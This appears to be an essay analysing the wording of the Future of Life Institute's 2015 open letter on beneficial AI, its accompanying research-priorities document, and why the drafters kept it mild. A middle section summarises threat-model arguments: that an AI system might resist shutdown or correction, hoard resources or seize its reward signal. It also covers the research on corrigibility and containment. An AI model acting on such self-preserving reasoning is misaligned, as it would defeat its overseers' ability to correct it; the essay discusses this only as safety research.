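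Neither adjective has a separate definition in the letter. In the Future of Life Institute's priorities document, "beneficial" means beneficial to society, and a system is "robust" if those benefits are guaranteed. A medical program that helps most patients but fails unpredictably would be beneficial without being robust. "Guaranteed" is a stricter standard than any in the letter, and the drafters listed four kinds of research that might help to meet it:

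- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, so that people can correct a mistake in its design.

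The difference between verification and validity shows why a guarantee is hard to give. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". For a self-driving car, φ might include a limit on how sharply other cars can brake, and ψ might be that the car never hits another car. Even with a flawless proof, the car can still do harm if φ is false on a real road or ψ leaves out something people care about.

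The drafters took an example of a bad ψ from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. Research on robustness could therefore deliver only part of what the signers recommended.

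Researchers who never think about superintelligence also face these problems. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a Communications of the ACM video that accompanied his article with Horvitz, Dietterich describes a system that has to recommend treatment for a patient with a new disease. He considers robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

### "What we want them to do"

The drafters restated "robust and beneficial" as the requirement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". "Must" is the letter's only word of obligation, and it applies to the systems, not to the companies that build them.

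When *AI Magazine* reprinted the Future of Life Institute's letter, the magazine's editor noted that the earliest signatories are listed in the order they signed. Russell is first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. All four explained during 2015 what worried them, and their explanations show how much the clause could cover.

Russell gave the more alarming reading in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The magazine also reported that he drafted the letter, so Selman is not the only contributor journalists named. Russell thought the most convincing argument for concern was that people could build a system that is extremely good at pursuing an objective that "isn't quite right". He cited Bostrom's example of a machine that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them. He also gave the example of a household robot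 that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry.

Dietterich and Horvitz listed five nearer-term risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, failures to instruct a system correctly, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. They thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They still wanted researchers to study the loss of control of AI, including those who considered the risks "very small and far in the future". In Popular Science, Selman gave the example of a mortgage company's program that digs too deep into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law.

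Despite the difference in tone between these readings, Dietterich, Horvitz and Russell all feared a machine that carries out a badly stated instruction too well. Dietterich and Horvitz describe a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and a car that might then drive at 125 miles an hour. They call this the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem and regard many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence as variations on it. They disagreed with Russell about how powerful such a machine might become, but favored similar remedies. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems that work out what people intend and stop to ask for directions. Russell was working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behavior and infers what the person values. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that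 the owner values coffee.

The clause leaves two difficulties open. People often ask for something other than what they want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives the example of self-driving cars in San Francisco that stalled in the street to avoid a plastic bag because their programmers had told them to avoid moving objects. It is also unclear who "we" are. A program that helps a thief does what its user wants but does not benefit society. Russell called differences in human values "an intrinsic problem" and suggested that machines might do nothing where values conflict, though he thought that could be difficult too. The drafters joined the two descriptions with a colon, treating what people want and what is good for society as the same thing, and no signer had to explain how they fit together.

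### The attachment and the summary

The third paragraph also refers to the attached priorities document, which contains "many examples" of useful research directions. Signing could mean agreeing that the listed directions, including those on superintelligence, could help, or only that this general kind of research was worthwhile. The second, looser reading seems fairer because the drafters kept revising the document after people had signed. The *AI Magazine* version of the Future of Life Institute's document nonetheless counts over 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here", although it is not clear that the signers agreed to those specific priorities.

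Researchers with very different aims could find their own work in the list of research priorities. The list quotes a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. That argument supports safety research for the sake of AI's own success. Both men signed the letter, although Etzioni disliked the warnings about superintelligence. At the other extreme, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out an agenda for preventing human extinction and noted that many of its research directions could count as approaches to the 2015 priorities.

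The fourth paragraph, a single sentence, repeats that the research is "important and timely" and adds that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The added claim matters because Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could work productively on evil AI. It is also easy to accept, since a signer who thought only the software verification work was concrete could still honestly agree with it.

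### What signers did not have to accept

Several demands that people associate with warnings about AI do not appear in the letter:

- The drafters gave no date for human-level AI.
- They did not estimate the probability of a disaster. The argument that a "non-negligible" chance of very capable AI justifies some research is only in the attachment.
- They did not ask for regulation, although Elon Musk had called for it three months earlier. In the attachment they asked which policies were worth studying and did not recommend one.
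- They did not ask anyone to slow down. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* told readers that the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research.
- They imposed no duty on companies to test their systems, publish anything or spend money. The conclusion that the drafters later added to the priorities document does mention a duty to make AI's impact beneficial, but assigns it to AI researchers.

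Signers did not promise to do the research themselves. Tilli (2015), a Future of Humanity Institute researcher who signed the letter, described it in Slate as a call for "a change in A.I. research priorities". This goes a little beyond the text, since the budget for safety research could grow without changing any other priority.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". Lawyers have a theory of how people can agree on what to do without agreeing on what they think. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that judges who disagree about basic values often decide cases together by reaching an "incompletely theorized agreement". They agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, without addressing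 the deeper reasons. Similarly, people may support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure one might provide a medicine.

Sunstein also describes the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had no common theory of punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, others to choose the sentences that best deter crime. The commissioners adopted neither approach and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people live together, partly because the losing side in a case does not have to renounce its ideals. Likewise, Bostrom and a skeptic who didn't share his fears could both sign the letter without changing their views.

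A small survey suggests that many people outside the conference combined these views. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) reports just over 70 replies from its students, staff, alumni and associates. Of these, 68 per cent did not expect AI to threaten human existence, and 66 per cent thought research on its possible harm to society was worth funding. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third held both views. Among eleven current and former faculty members, nine saw no existential threat and seven favored the research, so at least five held both views. The institute admits the survey was unscientific, and it did not ask respondents about signing the letter.

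Sunstein's idea fits the letter less well in other respects. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. The drafters did this when they attached a list of research topics, but they became more abstract when they described the danger as "pitfalls", which is vaguer than either "extinction" or "bugs". In this respect the letter resembles the agreements on broad formulas, such as freedom of speech, that *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) considers crucial to writing constitutions. Legislators do something similar when they require regulation to be "feasible" and leave an agency to work out what that means. Quanta Magazine reported that by the end of March 2015 about 300 research groups had applied for grants that Musk was funding. Whoever chose among them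 had to decide what counted as robust and beneficial, and most of the thousands of signers had no part in that decision.

Judges also have to decide the case in front of them, but a researcher who disliked the letter could ignore it, so the signatures came from people who already found the text acceptable. The leading signers' reasons also overlapped more than the theory requires, since Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz all feared badly stated instructions.

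Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy researchers, whom they see as loosely divided between those studying present harms and those studying long-term ones. They say the two groups already cooperate on military AI, in work that has included the Future of Life Institute. They think such agreements are useful when a disagreement looks intractable and people urgently need to act. The disagreement in 2015 did look intractable, since Brooks and many of the people at the conference had opposite expectations about human-level AI. The urgent need to act is doubtful, because signers had agreed only that the research was timely.

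Stix and Maas also warn about agreements on principles too broad to imply any particular action. They contrast "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme with specified safety tests. The letter's line "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" is closer to the vague example, though the attached research topics make up for some of the vagueness. Stix and Maas add that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties have not examined where their support for each other would end. The signers of 2015 gave up very little by supporting more research, whatever they believed. A proposal to regulate AI or slow it down would have forced them to compare their estimates of the danger, which they did not have to do to sign the letter.

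## Which alarming words does the letter leave out, and where did the concern go?

Tegmark said the most alarmist word in the letter was "pitfalls", and a word count supports him. "Pitfalls" occurs once in about 450 words, while words built on "benefit" occur six times. "Risk", "danger", "threat", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not occur. The drafters wrote about losing control of AI in the attached priorities document instead. Its most worrying passage comes near the end and takes its strongest words from Eric Horvitz, a former president of the AAAI. Tegmark and Russell had been far blunter in an op-ed nine months earlier. They very probably kept the letter mild on purpose, but neither has said so outright, and no published source shows anyone removing a particular word.

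### Counting the words

The Future of Life Institute's letter uses "benefits" twice in its second paragraph, "benefit" twice in its third, and "beneficial" once in each of the last two paragraphs and once in the title, for a total of seven. The count for the whole web page is higher because the institute repeats part of the second paragraph in a box at the top. "Research," the only thing the letter asks for, occurs thirteen times.

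The letter uses some words that might sound worrying only in harmless phrases. "Control" appears only in "control theory", the mathematics of keeping something like an aircraft on a steady course. "Security" appears only in "computer security", and "long-term" only in the name of the AAAI panel. The letter also omits "harm", "catastrophe" and "humanity".

The most surprising omission is "safety". FLI's first major goal was to make AI-safety research mainstream, and Tegmark calls the letter "safety-research-endorsing" in his book. On the day of its release, Musk tweeted that the world's top AI developers had signed a letter "calling for AI-safety research". The drafters instead used "robust", which engineers already applied to systems that keep working when conditions change. Perhaps this wording also made the letter easier to sign, since nobody had to concede that existing AI was unsafe.

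A text can be frightening without any of these words, so counting them is a crude test. The 2014 op-ed also lacks "danger", "threat", "safety" and "extinction", yet it is not at all mild.

### The op-ed of April 2014

After *The New York Times* and others rejected the op-ed Tegmark had co-written with Stephen Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, he posted it on his Huffington Post blog as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Arianna Huffington emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the site's front page. Tegmark believes this prominence led reporters to start writing about AI safety and continue until the end of 2014.

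The authors tied their article to the release of *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about superhuman AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". *The Independent* in London ran nearly the same text while the film was in cinemas. Its headline combined the name of Stephen Hawking, the most famous of the four authors, with a question about whether people were taking AI seriously enough. It didn't name the other three, including the one who worked in AI.

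They ordered the dangers by how soon each might arrive. Armies were already considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. Somewhat later, AI might transform the economy and bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". Further ahead, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as I. J. Good had argued, until they could outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They then imagined a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, they wrote, but this was more or less what was happening with AI.

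Very little of this is in the letter, and yet the two texts are closely related:

| Op-ed, *Independent* version, 2014 | Letter, January 2015 |
|---|---|
| AI research "is now progressing rapidly" | AI research "is progressing steadily" |
| "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments" | "a virtuous cycle", prompting "greater investments in research" |
| "the eradication of war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list" | "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable" |
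| Creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and "might also be the last" | Nothing comparable |
| The long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all" | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" |
| "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks" | "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls" |

The sentence between the second and third rows, that everything civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence, is almost identical in both texts. The letter's most optimistic passage is therefore also its oldest traceable part. The drafters dropped "war" from the evils that AI might eradicate. Nobody has explained why, though a promise to end war would have seemed odd alongside an attachment that raises the question of how to regulate autonomous weapons.

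In the op-ed by Hawking and his co-authors, the passage on benefits is immediately followed by the remark that success might be the last event in human history. The letter instead moves from benefits to "potential pitfalls". Excluding the headline and the name of a research centre, the op-ed uses "benefits" and "risks" three times each. The letter has six words for benefit and uses "pitfalls" once.

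The drafters also changed how they spoke about AI researchers. The op-ed asked whether the experts were doing everything possible to ensure a good outcome, and answered, "Wrong." It said hardly anyone outside four nonprofits, including FLI itself, did serious research on these issues. The letter doesn't mention this neglect and credits the AAAI panel and other projects with having already begun this research, so a researcher could sign it without accepting a reprimand.

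The op-ed was meant for a much wider audience. Its last sentence, in the Huffington Post version, addresses all of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The op-ed did not mention robots, but Wei reposted its second half as *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The same people were involved in both texts, so a change of authorship cannot explain the change of tone. Russell and Tegmark helped lead the conference and drafted the priorities document, and the signatures that *AI Magazine* printed with the Future of Life Institute's letter include all four people who wrote the op-ed. There is also no sign that they had stopped worrying. About a month before his name appeared under a warning about "pitfalls", Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The University of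 Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Newsletter* (2015) described the two texts one after the other, pointed out the shared names and called the letter "rather modest".

The purpose had changed from attracting readers, as an op-ed must, to attracting signatures from people who disliked alarm. More people had also had a say by then. Ju (2015), in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, reports that Bart Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes "helped write" the letter. This university news story is unreliable on details. Gomes is neither in the conference photograph nor among the named reviewers of the priorities document, and Ju also says the letter urges policymakers and the public to explore "risks", which it does not do. But Popular Science had independently named Selman as a contributor, so he probably had some part in it.

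### Loss of control in the priorities document

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the Future of Life Institute's priorities document, discusses control twice. The short-term half covers vehicles and weapons, and its questions could interest an engineer who doesn't care about superintelligence. It calls for research on how a self-driving car should hand over to a person, and on whether people should be "in the loop", approving decisions, or "on the loop", watching and ready to step in.

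The long-term half contains the argument that the letter leaves out. A system that always picks the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given another job, because either would leave the task undone. Avoiding this is "a natural subgoal" whatever the task is, and the system doesn't need to fear death or want power to pursue it. People who tried to deactivate the system or change how it makes decisions would have difficulty, because it "would rationally avoid these changes". The drafters recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist such correction. One idea was to design a system's goals so that it would not try to avoid being shut down.

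"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document that accompanied the letter, applies similar reasoning to resources. Information, freedom of action and safety from disruption are useful for many tasks, so a capable system might try to get more of them. The document suggests studying goals of limited scope, and systems that give little weight to the distant future and so gain less by stockpiling. It also suggests experiments on simple systems that already try to acquire resources.

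Other long-term passages cover related problems. A system trained by rewards might learn to seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the work. If researchers cannot solve the problems of validity and control, they may need "containers" for AI systems whose behavior they do not trust. Much of this comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the drafters cited repeatedly, but the passages read like a list of open problems in computer science. The drafters introduced the general claim about losing control with "It has been argued that" and described the possible results only as "problematic" or "undesired consequences".

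The language becomes openly alarming only in two quotations on the eighth page, just before the conclusion. One is from the AAAI panel's interim report, by Horvitz and Selman. The other is from Horvitz's 2014 paper on the One Hundred Year Study, a Stanford project that grew out of the panel. There, Horvitz raised the possibility that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". He then asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?", and what research might help to address "a dangerous superintelligence".

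"Threaten", "dystopic" and "dangerous" occur nowhere else in the document. Outside the quotations, the drafters used "risk" four times, once about privacy, once about cyberattacks and twice about policy in general, but never about superintelligence. "Extinction" does not appear at all, even in the quotations.

A skeptic could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, but could hardly claim that Horvitz didn't understand AI. The drafters may have quoted Horvitz for that reason, or they may simply have been reporting what earlier projects had recommended, which is how they introduced both passages.

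Unlike the letter, the quotation from the panel includes the members' "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", followed by an ellipsis. The ellipsis replaces their skepticism about a coming "singularity" and about large-scale loss of control. The drafters therefore cut the panel's doubt that people would lose control of AI from a section on how that might happen. They may only have wanted to save space, but the cut makes the concern look better supported than it was, so whoever made it was not trying to soften everything.

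Popular Science attributed the division between the two texts to some AI researchers' extreme concern about superintelligence, which led FLI to include a section on it in the companion document. The magazine considered these researchers an extreme minority. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence found control to be "a significant theme" of the long-term priorities but noted that the intelligence explosion came up only at the end, and with some skepticism.

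### Evidence that the omissions were deliberate

The organizers almost certainly meant the letter to reassure. The best evidence is what two people said about its purpose in the week it came out. Selman told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told the same magazine that they had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". She was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence.

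The letter's mild wording does not show that anyone was understating a fear. Selman was not very worried about an AI takeover, so for him the wording was accurate. The magazine's reporter also thought FLI was in no hurry about superintelligence. When Musk announced his $10 million for research, the reporter had to add a correction, admitting to having "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence".

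Tegmark had stronger fears, but he has said less about what he intended for the letter. His remark about "pitfalls" describes the finished text, and he made it two years later while complaining about the headlines the letter received. He was evidently surprised that such a mild word had not led to milder coverage, but he does not say that he or anyone else chose it for that purpose.

He is much more explicit about other wording. He says the organizers gave the conference the least alarmist title they could think of, and that Meia Chita-Tegmark insisted on a positive name for the institute. The same small group therefore chose less frightening wording at least twice, and probably did so again in the letter, which they circulated at that conference. This is only indirect evidence about the letter, though, and the group did not avoid alarming language everywhere. The University of Georgia newsletter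 quotes a description of FLI as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", so anyone who looked up the letter's publisher could have learned of that concern.

Tegmark also raised the subject in San Juan. On the evening of 4 January, by his own account, he told the participants that they agreed on the need for more research to keep AI beneficial, and that there were many concrete directions to work on right away. The letter's last sentence makes nearly the same points. He then added that there had been talk of "serious risks" in the session. The word "risks" does not appear in the letter he was asking them to sign.

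FLI's announcement of 11 January also uses mild language. Galef needed nobody's signature for it and could have mentioned risk or safety, but wrote only of making AI "robust and beneficial". The notice is very short, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that FLI preferred the mild language and did not use it only to satisfy reluctant signers.

The drafters clearly had the op-ed's sentences at hand, and they wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls" where the op-ed had "the risks". They almost certainly noticed the difference. They may have had more than one reason for the change, since "pitfalls" also suits lawsuits and unemployment, which take up much of the attachment. One sentence in the attachment's discussion of policy uses "pitfalls" and "risks" interchangeably, so they had no general rule against "risk".

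The phrase "potential pitfalls" also appears in the introduction to the priorities document, which was probably the model for the letter. If the phrase was already there in late 2014, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark chose the milder word before most of the people in San Juan had seen the text, and no skeptic had to ask for it.

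## Why did the organizers think understatement was necessary?

The organizers expected frightening language to drive away the AI researchers whose support they most wanted. Max Tegmark makes five arguments that support this view, mostly in *Life 3.0*, though he offers them as reasons for FLI's whole campaign and never applies them to the letter's wording. They explain well why a mild text would attract more signers, but are less helpful on what the signatures would prove, because signing a text that almost anyone would sign is little evidence of what a person believes.

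Bart Selman, who probably helped write the letter, came closer to explaining its tone. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in the week of the letter's release that he wanted AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety, and that he wanted the letter to be informative but not alarmist for policymakers and the public.

### Concerned researchers kept quiet

According to Tegmark, mainstream AI researchers before 2015 often dismissed talk of AI risk as "Luddite scaremongering aimed at impeding AI progress". Many who shared the concern hesitated to voice it because they did not want to look alarmist. Signing a strongly worded letter would have made their concern public. By signing a mild one, they could support the research without revealing how worried they were.

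Tegmark doesn't name or count these researchers, and people who keep quiet are hard to survey. Some of their colleagues did speak up, including Eric Horvitz, who commissioned the AAAI panel in 2008, and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2014 op-ed. But both were eminent enough to survive disapproval, so their example doesn't show that a junior researcher could have safely done the same. The label was certainly in use, and people kept using it after the letter was published. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quoted Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, who called Musk's remarks "alarmist".

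Even if many researchers were keeping quiet, mild wording was not the only possible remedy. The organizers of a 2023 statement on extinction also thought that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, as they wrote in a preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, but they hoped a short, blunt statement would make it easier. That can work if many people privately agree and are waiting for others to speak, but it leaves the signers exposed if few do. FLI's founders were outsiders and had little means of knowing in 2014 how many researchers shared their concern, so a mild text was the safer choice.

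Other people disliked alarm because they thought it would hold AI back. Tegmark describes a debate in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, told Musk that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Page worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead the military to take over the technology. FLI could not ignore such views, since Google owned DeepMind and employed several other early signers. FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. FLI wants to win this race by using safety research to speed up the wisdom, not by impeding the technology. A letter that treated AI mainly as a danger would have made that approach harder to believe.

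### "From worrying to working"

According to Tegmark, FLI wanted the conference to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working". It wanted researchers to stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on projects they could start right away.

Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported a similar aim for Bloomberg on 4 February 2015, less than a month after the letter's release. They wrote that Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between signers who considered superintelligent AI a significant existential risk and signers such as Oren Etzioni, who believed that the media's one-sided attention to the alleged risks was impugning the field. Their report matters more than most of what Tegmark wrote later because it is about the letter itself and he had not yet had two years to reflect on its success.

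Etzioni's views were a good test of whether such common ground existed. On 9 December 2014, less than a month before the conference, the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) published extracts from his reply to Musk and Hawking. He thought the popular dystopian picture of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He attributed the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He also pointed out that the research was at an early stage, since programs could not yet read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests.

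Nothing in the letter contradicts this. The priorities document does challenge it, in its passage on why a machine might resist being switched off, but Etzioni could sign the letter without taking a position on that argument. If the letter had included the argument, he could not have signed without contradicting the essay he had just published.

Other supporters gave reasons that had little to do with extinction. Francesca Rossi, a member of the organizing committee, told New Scientist it was important for everybody to know that AI researchers were "seriously thinking about these concerns and ethical issues". She was defending her profession's reputation, much as Etzioni wanted to. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and had been in San Juan, gave a more hopeful motive in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI would change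 the world for the better if people planned carefully, and that this belief had brought the signers together. He mentioned Hawking's warning about human-level AI, but thought such AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries. He argued that researchers would need that time and could begin with existing systems, such as the trading algorithms that had a role in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

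The participants in San Juan also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Tegmark mentions a poll in which the AI researchers there guessed when it would become at least 50 per cent likely. The median answer was 2055 according to his book and 2045 according to the Future of Life Institute, so the exact figure is uncertain. Some guessed hundreds of years. Whichever median is right, a letter that named a date would have divided the people it was supposed to unite.

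Selman's next project shows that a researcher could start working on superintelligence without first worrying about it. In January he told Popular Science that he was not worried, partly because something possible in principle with unlimited resources may remain impossible in practice. He thought people who had worked on AI for 20 or 30 years understood this better than newcomers. By August, Ju reported, he and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes had a grant from Musk's donation to predict whether and when superintelligence might be possible. He still regarded AI's effect on jobs as a nearer and possibly neglected problem. Selman had helped to organize the conference, so he needed less persuading than most skeptics, but his taking up this work was the kind of result Tegmark hoped for.

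### A small risk and a modest investment

Tegmark's comparison of safety research to home insurance becomes more exact with some arithmetic. Suppose a research programme costs C, a disaster would cost L and has probability p, and the research would remove a fraction r of that probability. The research is worth its price if

p × r × L > C.

In an invented example, the research costs $10 million and the disaster, which has a 1 per cent probability, would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 trillion, so the research pays for itself if it removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, the research has to remove one part in 1,000. People whose estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold could therefore approve the same budget, which supports Tegmark's claim that they need not settle their disagreement first.

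But the calculation depends on r. Andrew Ng said he did not know how to work productively on evil AI, which implies that r was close to zero. In that case even a large risk would not justify the spending. He also thought that worrying about AI risk could slow the field down, which would add to C. To answer him, FLI needed examples of research that might succeed, which the priorities document listed. The calculation also justifies almost any expense if L is large enough, as it is with Bostrom's figures of trillions of future minds, so the argument is likely to persuade a skeptic only if the sum requested is modest.

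Insurance is also an odd comparison, because a policy pays the owner after a fire and does nothing to prevent one. In his essay for Edge, Tegmark makes a better comparison, to the fire extinguishers and safety codes that people developed after learning to make fire. Safety research, like an extinguisher, is meant to reduce the damage. But people learned what a fire code should contain from many fires, and those who fear superintelligence doubt that humanity would get a second chance.

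The argument only partly explains the understatement. It explains why the letter did not need to call the risk high, but not why the letter avoids the word "risk" altogether, since arguing for insurance against a danger requires naming the danger. The drafters openly argued from a "non-negligible" probability in the attachment, and they could have put a sentence of that argument in the letter.

### Offering the press no quarrel

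Tegmark thinks the media made the debate over AI safety look more controversial than it was, because an article that proclaims doom with an out-of-context quotation can attract more clicks than a balanced one. As a result, two people who know each other's views only from the newspapers will probably think they disagree more than they do. He gives the example of a skeptic who has read about Bill Gates only in a British tabloid and mistakenly thinks Gates believes superintelligence is imminent.

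Besides banning the press and giving the conference a mild title, the organizers acted on this belief by playing down Musk's donation the same weekend they were circulating the letter. Musk was due to announce it on the evening of 4 January, two days before an important SpaceX rocket launch. Fifteen minutes before they had to leave for the session, his assistant called to say that he might not make the announcement, because the SpaceX team did not want other news about him to distract from the launch. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, pointed out that the AI community didn't want media attention either. They agreed that Musk would announce the gift without giving an amount, so that it would not be newsworthy, and that Tegmark would require the audience to keep it secret.

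The organizers had not always wanted to avoid attention. Tegmark was delighted when the 2014 op-ed set off a wave of coverage, which helped to make AI risk a subject that researchers had to respond to. But the coverage also annoyed many of the researchers whom FLI then had to win over, so the institute had to play down the alarm that had earlier helped it.

The letter's understated wording could not keep its signers from saying frightening things elsewhere, where reporters could still quote them. Four days after the letter's release, Musk made his donation public with a video, and Popular Science quoted him as saying in it that one could imagine "scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Tegmark complained about scaremongering journalists in his Edge essay, but he also wrote there that thinking machines might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humankind, and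 that running unprepared toward their arrival would be "just plain stupid".

Part of the dispute was real, since Etzioni and Rodney Brooks had set out their disagreements with Bostrom in their own essays. The mild wording could still protect individual signers, because the letter contained no sentence about human extinction that a reporter could attribute to all of them. That must have mattered to someone like Etzioni.

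### Expert signatures as an answer to critics

Skeptics often said that the people who worried about AI did not understand it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned this in his talk in San Juan. They laughed because so many of them built AI systems for a living. A list of signatures could show outsiders that people who built AI were also worried about it.

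The list of signatories looked impressive from the first day. CSER's notice of 11 January named leaders of the field alongside Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom skeptics could more easily dismiss. Volunteers in India and Boston then took shifts checking new signatures by hand to remove prank names, such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet", that would have hurt FLI's credibility. Tegmark concludes that critics could no longer easily dismiss worried people as ignorant, since they would have had to call leading AI researchers ignorant too.

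His conclusion follows only if the leading researchers were themselves concerned, and signing the letter did not require them to say they were. Their signatures refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher supported this kind of work, but did not show whether most such researchers saw any great danger, and people kept saying that most didn't. In its headline for Bass and Clark's article, Bloomberg asked whether Musk was right about AI and answered that researchers didn't think so.

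In April the Future of Life Institute (2015) was pleased that the public conversation was moving so quickly from "Are these concerns legitimate?" to how to handle them. A month later, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) was still discussing whether the concerns were legitimate. The writer noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted "actual AI researchers", starting with Etzioni, who had signed the letter.

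Etzioni later wrote "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", based on his own survey of AI researchers. MIT Technology Review's "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence" replied that he had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential. Etzioni's article did not contradict his signature on the open letter, because the letter had not called superintelligence a threat.

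A text about danger is much better suited to an argument from signatures. According to AInauten's *Experts are warning*, Russell made that argument again in 2026, when 1,367 researchers and engineers at the leading AI laboratories signed a letter that pointed to a dangerous moment in AI development. He used the argument to counter the view that catastrophic risk was science fiction and a fringe position.

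### A toy example with ten researchers

Invented numbers make it easier to see the conflict between gathering signatures and learning from them. Suppose ten researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. If "very worried" means an estimate of 10 per cent or more, three of the ten are very worried, so an observer who picks a researcher at random has a 30 per cent chance of finding a very worried one.

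Now offer the group three texts, and suppose that each researcher signs if their estimate is high enough:

| Text | Lowest estimate at which a researcher signs | Signatures | Very worried signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: "AI poses a serious risk of human extinction" | 10% | 3 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Middling: "Even a small risk of extinction justifies some research" | 1% | 7 | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Mild: "More research should keep AI robust and beneficial" | 0.1% | 9 | 3 of 9 (33%) |

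The mild text gets three times as many signatures as the strong one. But an observer can be certain that anyone who signed the strong text is very worried, whereas learning that someone signed the mild text only raises the chance from 30 to 33 per cent. If the researcher who sees no risk of extinction also signs the mild text, perhaps because of an interest in faulty software, all ten names appear on it. The chance is then back at 30 per cent, so the observer learns nothing from a signature about the signer's fear of extinction.

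Fear of embarrassment changes the result for the strong text. Suppose the researchers at 10 and 20 per cent will sign it only if at least four other people do. Only three people agree with it, so both hold back and the strong text gets one signature. An observer would then conclude that one researcher in ten is very worried, when the true number is three. Both reluctant researchers can sign the mild text, because many others sign it too. This shows public support for the research, but the observer still cannot distinguish them from the other signatories.

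Real researchers do not consult a threshold before signing a letter, and some refuse to sign any letter on principle. But the example shows why Tegmark's arguments are in tension. Mild wording helps recruit timid people and skeptics, but their willingness to sign it makes the signatures weaker evidence that experts are worried. FLI chose a letter like the mild text and put a version of the middling one in the attachment, which signers could accept or reject.

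### Musk's objection

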